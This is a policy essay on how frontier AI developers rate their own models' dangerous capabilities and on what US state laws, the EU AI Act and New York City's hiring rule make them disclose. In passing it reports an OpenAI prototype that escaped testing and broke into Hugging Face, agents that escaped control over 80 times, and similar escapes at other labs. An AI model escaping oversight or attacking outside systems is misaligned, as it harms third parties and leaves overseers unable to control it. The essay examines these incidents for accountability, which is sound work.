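The incident also showed that underestimating a model can leave a safeguard missing when it is needed. OpenAI had not been monitoring the prototype when it escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This looks like an honest mistake, and nothing suggests the kind of deliberate understatement that a fine could deter.

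Johnston connected this to the February dispute, when OpenAI had justified not applying misalignment safeguards by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy. Now its models had worked alone for days. "So where are the safeguards now?" he asked. The connection is real but weaker than it sounds, because the disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could say that a test run is not a deployment. Even a company that accepted the critics' reading in February might not have monitored this test.

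### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI was more forthcoming about Astra, a model not involved in the break-in. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI published its firm classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Acting on these verdicts took substantial computing power and delayed training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. After the July incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28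 August.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its framework's instruction to "halt further development". It stopped some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls, and it restarted the largest run four days before it announced the Critical rating. OpenAI would presumably argue that the instruction applies only once a model has reached Critical, and that the safeguards were ready by then. A critic could point out that the framework also requires extra protection during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI added protection in August, so the two sides would disagree about whether it added enough.

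Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient for a Critical model, because OpenAI has not published a standard for them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Constantin describes a rewrite. But version 2 was still current late in the year, and it doesn't specify the safeguards for a Critical model. The September announcement does describe safeguards, and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that is sufficient, because the company has not published its target.

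The September announcement also bears on the July dispute. In its opening paragraph, OpenAI explains the Critical rating in ordinary language, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This explanation leaves out the phrase "of all severity levels." OpenAI quotes the full definition further down but never explains how it interpreted the phrase or how the evidence satisfied it. Its evidence is mainly Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, along with two previously unknown flaws the model came across during another test.

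This suggests that OpenAI interpreted the threshold rather generously. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had said the threshold sounded "extremely high". If a browser and an operating system were enough for Astra, the critics' case about the July prototype looks stronger than it did at the time.

The prototype might still fail to meet the threshold. OpenAI's experts chose Astra's targets for their defences, and the announcements describe no comparable trial of the prototype. If OpenAI had published its interpretation of the threshold with the Astra verdict, Calvin or Wildeford could have applied it to what was known about the prototype and asked OpenAI to explain any difference. Without that interpretation, they would have to guess which parts of the definition OpenAI takes literally.

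### A negative verdict that a critic accepted

Outsiders sometimes agree with the developer's classification. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but he doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

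This objection differs in kind from those against OpenAI. It doesn't dispute the threshold's wording, and it would hold even if Anthropic had scored every test correctly. If a model's successor were much better at designing experiments but the tests measured this poorly, its scores would rise only slightly. The developer would again sincerely classify the model as below the threshold, and the first clear sign of the change might come from someone using it.

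Anthropic could partly meet the objection by testing partly trained versions more often, or by showing that its tests had caught earlier jumps in capability in time. But a procedure for contesting only wrong classifications would exclude Mowshowitz's doubt, because a critic can accept the classification and still doubt the tests. That would be a pity, since such doubts are probably easier to act on before a model crosses the threshold than after.

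OpenAI's models are probably not the only ones whose behavior calls their ratings into question. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* mentions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

| Case in 2026 | What was public | What was missing | Who had to answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity (February) | The framework, the test results and OpenAI's note on its wording | A threshold and a reliable test for long-range autonomy | OpenAI, but only if the attorney general chose to enforce SB 53 | OpenAI promised clearer wording but kept version 2 |
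| GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype (July) | OpenAI's account of the incident, and outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | A verdict on the prototype, and the meaning of "all severity levels" | Nobody, as far as the rating was concerned | OpenAI deactivated the prototype and extended its monitoring |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity (August and September) | Two dated findings, test results and a description of the safeguards | The standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI's reading of the threshold | Nobody; OpenAI informed the White House by choice | OpenAI delayed the release and promised a new framework |
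| Claude Mythos 5.2, below the higher biology threshold (November) | Anthropic's verdict and an account of its tests | Evidence that the tests would give early warning | Nobody | The verdict stood |

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident. Critics had been unable to compel the company to respond, but a lawsuit does. However, the allegations that have drawn attention so far are not about how OpenAI rates its models.

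The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and meanwhile assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds the allegation that OpenAI flouted its own policies.

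This last allegation resembles the Midas Project's February complaint, but there is no public sign that Bonta acted on it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's investigation began after the Hugging Face attack. These reporters also don't describe any allegation that OpenAI gave a model the wrong rating.

Bonta may have had little choice about which law to use. The Next Web cites reporting by Politico that the July incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, so that law did not require OpenAI to reveal it. General consumer law is broader and covers many kinds of misleading statements. A safety framework is a public statement about what a company will do, and a court that found OpenAI's assurances deceptive might later find the same of a rating that the company could not support. But it would be difficult to prove that a "not Critical"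 rating is false, because nobody has settled what Critical means.

The suit could also make developers warier of giving their models high ratings. Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models that it "knew to be dangerous", and a company's own finding that a model is High in cybersecurity could help to prove that it knew. OpenAI would then be in much the same position as Coors, which faced fines because of its own review.

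The financial penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of these as one violation, each defendant would owe little more than $200,000, which would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be far larger if the court counted each misled user. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to and change how it works, which could cost it much more.

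OpenAI says that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the technical report and the independent report it has published since July, and to its cooperation with the attorney general. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If his account is accurate, even an official with legal power to demand documents could not get the internal records needed to check a rating.

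Bonta has another source of leverage. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI in return for letting it restructure as a public benefit corporation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) thinks the most important one is that directors must consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when they decide safety and security questions. Whether a model is High or Critical seems to be such a question.

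## What do the laws on frontier models make developers disclose?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on *frontier models*, their term for AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The European Union regulates similar models under its AI Act. Under all of these laws, the developer makes the first classification, but the laws differ on who is told the result.

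The three state laws should give the public at least an outline of how a large developer assessed a model it releases, but none expressly requires the developer to publish a negative classification with its reasons. In the EU, a developer that wants to keep a very large model out of the stricter category has to argue its case to the European Commission, but not in public.

### Which models are covered?

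*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The statute's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

The laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This is a much lower bar than OpenAI's definition of "severe" harm, so a model could pose a legally catastrophic risk without meeting OpenAI's definition.

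Developers first classify a model under these laws by calculating how many operations it used, and only they have the records needed to do so. If a developer concludes that the model used fewer than 10^26 operations, it doesn't have to report on the model or tell anyone why. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The state's law contains no similar instruction about the capability thresholds that developers write for themselves.

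### What the public learns when a model comes out

California law requires a large developer to publish two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests models against them and which safeguards it then applies. The law sets no thresholds itself, but it requires the company to follow its own framework. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

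The laws are less clear about a company that keeps the text of its framework but changes its interpretation. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI left its framework unchanged and explained its interpretation in a system card. A regulator could call that a material modification, but OpenAI would presumably answer that it had not modified the framework.

The other document is a transparency report, due by the time the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps taken under the framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

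A summary of "results" probably has to say whether the model crossed a threshold, since that is what the assessment is meant to find out. But a developer could arguably comply by writing only that it had tested the model for help with biological weapons, that the model fell below its threshold, and that no outside evaluator took part. A virologist who read this would not learn which tests the company used, what the model scored or where the cutoff was. OpenAI's card for Astra gave all three for its main biology tests, which is more than the law clearly requires.

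New York's law is almost the same. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, requires a framework that describes the developer's approach "in detail", but doesn't require the same detail in the report on each model. Illinois's SB 315, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that people can verify claims about models more easily. This would help a researcher compare 20 reports at once, but only if developers put scores and cutoffs in them.

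All three laws also let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### The duty to give reasons that California dropped

California came close to requiring more. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to that month. They would have required developers to publish their threshold tests, the results and the reasoning behind their conclusions, whether they concluded that a model was above or below a threshold. A developer would also have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed certain thresholds.

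The bill already required developers to explain how they excluded any models from their safety protocols for posing no material catastrophic risk. The committee compared relying on self-assessment alone to letting students grade their own exams. It thought published thresholds would let outside experts test the same models and check the developer's report.

None of these duties is in the final law. By September, the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The changes it listed include simpler disclosure requirements, no independent audits, and a maximum penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million.

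*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, makes a reasonable case for a light law. It argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a biology threshold into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to disclose their reasoning, because a company can explain how it applied a threshold whatever the threshold is.

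### Models that stay inside the company

The laws require the public reports only for deployed models. In all three states, "deployment" means making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or testing it. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so none of these laws would have required a public report on it, even if all three had been in force.

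State officials may learn somewhat more than the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments on their websites.

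The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that hasn't assessed a prototype has nothing to summarise. The developer might still be breaking its own framework, which has to describe how it manages the risks of internal use. But an official would have to notice that a summary was missing, which is difficult without a list of the models the company is developing.

Incident reports won't reliably fill this gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the event qualifies in some other way, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk. The July draft would also have counted a loss of control that damaged property, which might have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

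### What happens if the verdict is wrong?

All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include a false claim that a model is below a threshold. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception rightly protects a company that tested carefully and missed something. It also helps a company whose threshold is vague enough to allow several reasonable readings.

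California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A fine of that size made almost no difference in the earlier example of a developer that saves $50 million by understating. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, and so does Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, a $3 million fine adds only $600,000 to the expected cost of understating. A court could find several violations in one case, but the total would probably still be small compared with the savings.

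Whistleblowers may matter more because they make exposure more likely. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include many of the people who test and classify models. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

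A tester who only thinks that the company has interpreted its threshold too generously is in a harder position, since this may be neither a violation nor an obvious danger. The state would not tell the public about the complaint either, because employees' reports are exempt from disclosure and the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

Illinois also protects whistleblowers and requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's final law neither protects whistleblowers nor requires outside audits, though earlier drafts did both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

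### New York's list and Illinois's auditors

New York's law includes a limited public register. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but the list doesn't include their models or any classifications of them.

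The office could go further without a new law, because it may adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. A rule that developers publish each threshold verdict with its reasons seems to fit, although a developer might argue in court that the legislature asked only for summaries. This looks like the easiest way to add such a duty in any of the three states.

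Illinois instead requires a large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's main section, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

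An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a required biology test or ignored a score above its cutoff. But the law only requires the auditor to check whether the company complied, not to retest the model or decide whether the cutoff was sensible. If the framework leaves a verdict to "holistic judgment", the auditor might only confirm that the right committee made that judgment.

Illinois's framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, but the law gives no separate start date for the reports on individual models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts their start in January 2028 too. That date makes sense for the risk summaries, which describe assessments made under a framework that the law doesn't require until then. In New York, the governor signed the original act in December 2025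 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Arguing with the European Commission

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of users.

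The European Commission's *Article 52* describes the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so the notice may arrive before training has finished. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model that the developer has not reported, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but it must give new reasons.

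This is closer than anything in the state laws to a duty to justify a negative classification, because the developer has to make the case and someone outside the company can reject it. But only the Commission is sure to see the argument. The Act also has a register for certain AI systems that companies have judged not to be high-risk, but high-risk is a separate category from systemic risk.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. Even a complete list would reveal little about negative classifications. If a model were missing, an outsider couldn't tell whether the Commission had accepted the developer's arguments or the developer had never notified it.

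A place on the list would show that a model is subject to extra duties, but not whether it has a particular capability, such as being able to help someone make a weapon. More specific findings belong in the documents that developers prepare under the EU's Code of Practice, which they can sign voluntarily to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send a Model Report on each systemic-risk model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

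According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must also describe how the company allocates responsibility for four tasks: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. The AI Office should learn more from this description than from a phrase like Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function".

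The public sees less, because the Code asks signatories to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it lets them remove sensitive material. A published summary should describe the results of the risk assessment in general terms so, as in California, it could give the conclusion without the scores that support it.

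### What the Commission can now demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to demand documents and information (Article 91), to evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), and to order the developer to take corrective measures (Article 93) (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no state agency an express power to test a model itself.

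The fines are also much larger. They can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million. In the earlier example, where the developer had a one-in-five chance of exposure, a fine of that size would cost it $120 million on average, more than twice the $50 million it saved by understating.

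The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the first request focused on systemic risk. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular developer had to answer questions, let alone whether the Commission doubted one of its classifications.

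Unreleased models are a weak point here too. Huxiu notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion may have put OpenAI's prototype outside the rules. Gao mentions in the same article that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. According to Stan, the Commission can evaluate models before release, but it can hardly do so if it doesn't know they exist.

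### Federal proposals and the Carnegie study

At the federal level, developers still classify their own models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026 executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five developers, but these voluntary tests don't replace the developers' own classifications. The government can also act on its own view of a model. In June 2026, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce standards. Developers might then still classify their models first, but no longer entirely by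 their own rules. The White House wants a light federal law that would override state laws and could remove even the summaries they require.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, gives the most detailed guidance on carrying out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under its approach, companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies check it. The paper recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also presents the level of detail in safety frameworks as an early choice that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

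That last point bears directly on classification. If California had required a detailed framework, OpenAI might have had to explain "all severity levels" before anyone needed to know whether a model had met that standard. But SB 53 doesn't clearly require developers to disclose "the evidence behind" a practice, since they can satisfy much of the law with summaries. The law is also weaker on checking than on disclosure. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and reviews incidents, but the law doesn't tell it to review a developer's decision about whether a model has reached a threshold. One of the study's writers now works at Anthropic. Another works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the study may well influence how the state proceeds.

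| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25; the Commission can add others |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public, from 2028 | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Report on each released model | Public summaries of assessments and results | Public summaries of assessments and results | The same, in machine-readable form | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
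| Must a negative classification come with published reasons? | No express duty | No express duty, but the regulator could probably add one | No express duty | No; the developer gives reasons to the Commission if it contests the presumption |
| Unreleased models | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state | May fall outside the rules |
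| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028, with a redacted public report | No |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel | No provision | Legal protection and confidential channels | A reporting channel run by the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
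| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

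## What happens when a company can declare itself exempt, with and without a register?

The EU's AI Act already provides for a public register of exemptions that companies claim for themselves, although it covers uses of AI rather than dangerous capabilities. A company that sells hiring software, for example, can declare that its product falls outside the strict rules, but it has to enter the declaration in a public database. New York City also regulates hiring software, but an employer there can decide, without telling anyone, that the law doesn't cover its tool. The EU's register has no practical effect until December 2027, so for now only New York's approach can be studied in practice.

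### The EU's exemption

The Act treats an AI system as "high-risk" if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. Companies that sell high-risk systems have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

Many products in these areas only do minor jobs. Article 6(3), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

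- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling roughly means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict how well they will do a job.

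A company whose software transcribes job interviews and groups each candidate's answers by question could reasonably call this preparatory work. If the software also scores each answer out of ten, it is probably profiling the candidates, and the company can't claim the exemption even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

The company makes this decision without needing anyone's approval. Under Article 6(4), it must write down its assessment before the product goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 49* also requires the company to register itself and the system before the sale.

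### What an entry contains

Annex VIII lists the information the company must submit. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* removed two of the nine items for exempt systems. The table follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, which marks the deletions, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which gives the current text.

| Information about an exempt system | Original Act | After the 2026 amendment |
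|---|---|---|
| Company's name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone who files on its behalf | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if any | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and other identifying details | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Which exemption condition the company relies on | Yes | Yes |
| Short summary of the grounds for the exemption | Yes | No |
| Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes |
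| EU countries where it is available | Yes | No |

Losing the summary of grounds is more serious. The interview company's entry could now say that its product "organises interview notes for recruiters" and that the company relies on the condition for preparatory work. Under the original Act, the company would also have had to explain why the condition applies, perhaps by stating that the software doesn't score or rank candidates. A customer or a rival could have checked that statement by using the product. Without it, they can still compare the stated purpose with the company's advertising, but they have to guess why the company thinks the condition applies.

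The list of countries mattered mainly to regulators. An official in Portugal could have used it to identify every exempt system on sale there, but will now have to find them another way.

A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* says the public part of the database should be free, searchable and machine-readable. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted part that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Those entries omit both the exemption condition the company relies on and its grounds for relying on it, so even an official with access has to request the company's assessment to learn why it considers the system exempt.

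The company keeps the written assessment until an authority asks for it. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation for member states, the assessment should at least explain how the system meets each required condition. Article 6(4) does not give journalists or rejected job applicants a right to see it.

### How an authority can overturn the declaration

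Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, if a market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempt system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If the authority finds that the company misclassified the system, it orders the company to comply with the high-risk rules and can set a deadline.

The company faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A company that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore escapes a fine under this article. But the authority has to prove a motive to fine any company that meets the deadline. The written assessment should help, since a company that wrote nothing, or ignored an obvious scoring feature, will find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

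Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority under Article 85, but Article 80 gives the complainant no role in the evaluation and doesn't require the authority to publish the result.

When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI might if it sold a hiring assistant, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system instead of a national authority. The European Union's 2026 regulation requires the AI Office to publish its decisions when it finds a breach. If national authorities ask it to act, a recital says it should tell them within four months whether it will, or explain why not, but there is no such commitment to outside researchers.

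### The attempt to abolish the entry

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop registration for exempt systems. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden". The industry group EAIF (2025) had called the requirement unnecessary a month earlier.

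The Commission estimated that all its proposed changes to the Act together would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The register's share of that is probably modest, because a company would still have had to write the full assessment. After that, filling in nine items, several of them names and addresses, shouldn't take long.

The Commission's argument also depends on the companies having classified their systems correctly. If they have, the register does little for safety. But it is mainly useful for finding systems that pose a significant risk even though the company says they don't.

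When member states asked how authorities would prevent abuse, the European Commission pointed to the written assessment, the Article 80 procedure and the right to complain. All three would have remained, but an authority can't request an assessment of a product it doesn't know about, and it needs a reason to begin an evaluation. Under Article 80, authorities are to take the database into account during checks. Without the entries, they would have depended much more on complaints and their own market research.

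The Commission also said the change would protect exempt companies from liability for failing to register. That would help a small firm that overlooked a formality. It would also mean that a missing entry, which is the easiest breach to prove, would no longer be a breach.

In January 2026, the EDPB (the board of the EU's national data-protection authorities) and the EDPS (the data-protection supervisor of the EU's own institutions) warned that the deletion would weaken accountability and encourage companies to claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The original Act required a company to register whether or not it claimed the exemption. Under the proposal, claiming it would have kept the product out of the database, giving companies another reason to do so. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* lists a further concern, that customers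 would find it harder to check a product before using it.

Before the Commission published its proposal, NGOs, trade unions and members of the public had cautioned against amending the Act and worried about weaker protection from AI's risks, according to a Commission staff paper circulated by the Council of the EU. Their comments were about the Act as a whole.

The amended text keeps the duty to register. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final regulation calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but deletes the summary of grounds. California had made a similar choice when it dropped the duty to give reasons.

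### Why there is no European evidence yet

The Article 6 rules that define high-risk uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* notes that the registration article formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the Commission explained to member states that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so duties that depend on that classification have no practical effect before then. Companies therefore can't claim an exemption yet.

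Nobody can therefore say how many companies will register, how accurate their entries will be or how often authorities will overturn them. The register may also be incomplete at first. Companies must register a system before putting it on the market, so products already on sale by December 2027 may not appear unless the company changes them substantially.

### New York City's silent exemptions

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

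The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply. It doesn't have to publish that conclusion, and applicants can't see how much weight the score received.

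*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) looked for the law's effects from an applicant's point of view. In the study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The investigators don't conclude from these figures that employers widely disobeyed the law, because an employer with no audit report might not be breaking it. The employer might not use hiring software, or might give the software's output too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, and the investigators call this result "null compliance". Even after a large search, they couldn't calculate a compliance rate, because they didn't know how many of the 391 employers the law covered.

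The published audits may be unrepresentative too. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above it. The tools may have been fair, but the study suggests that employers' discretion could also explain the pattern, since an employer with a bad result could decide that the law didn't cover its tool and publish nothing.

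The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city also had trouble detecting violations. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in roughly two years. When auditors tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls didn't reach the department properly.

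The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Some of the difference must come from how carefully each side looked. But the auditors counted potential violations, and a missing audit report breaks the law only if the employer uses a covered tool.

So the city's record is stronger evidence that undisclosed exemptions make a law hard to check than that employers abuse the exemptions. It also shows that a register wouldn't be enough without competent enforcement. The city's reviewers missed problems that other officials found at the same 32 companies, and a register would not have made their reviews more careful.

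### What a registered exemption would change

If New York required every employer that uses hiring software either to publish an audit or to register its reason for being exempt, some of the 373 employers without an audit report would have a register entry. If an applicant then took an automated video interview with an employer that had neither, the city could act on the missing entry without first finding out how much weight the recruiter gave the score.

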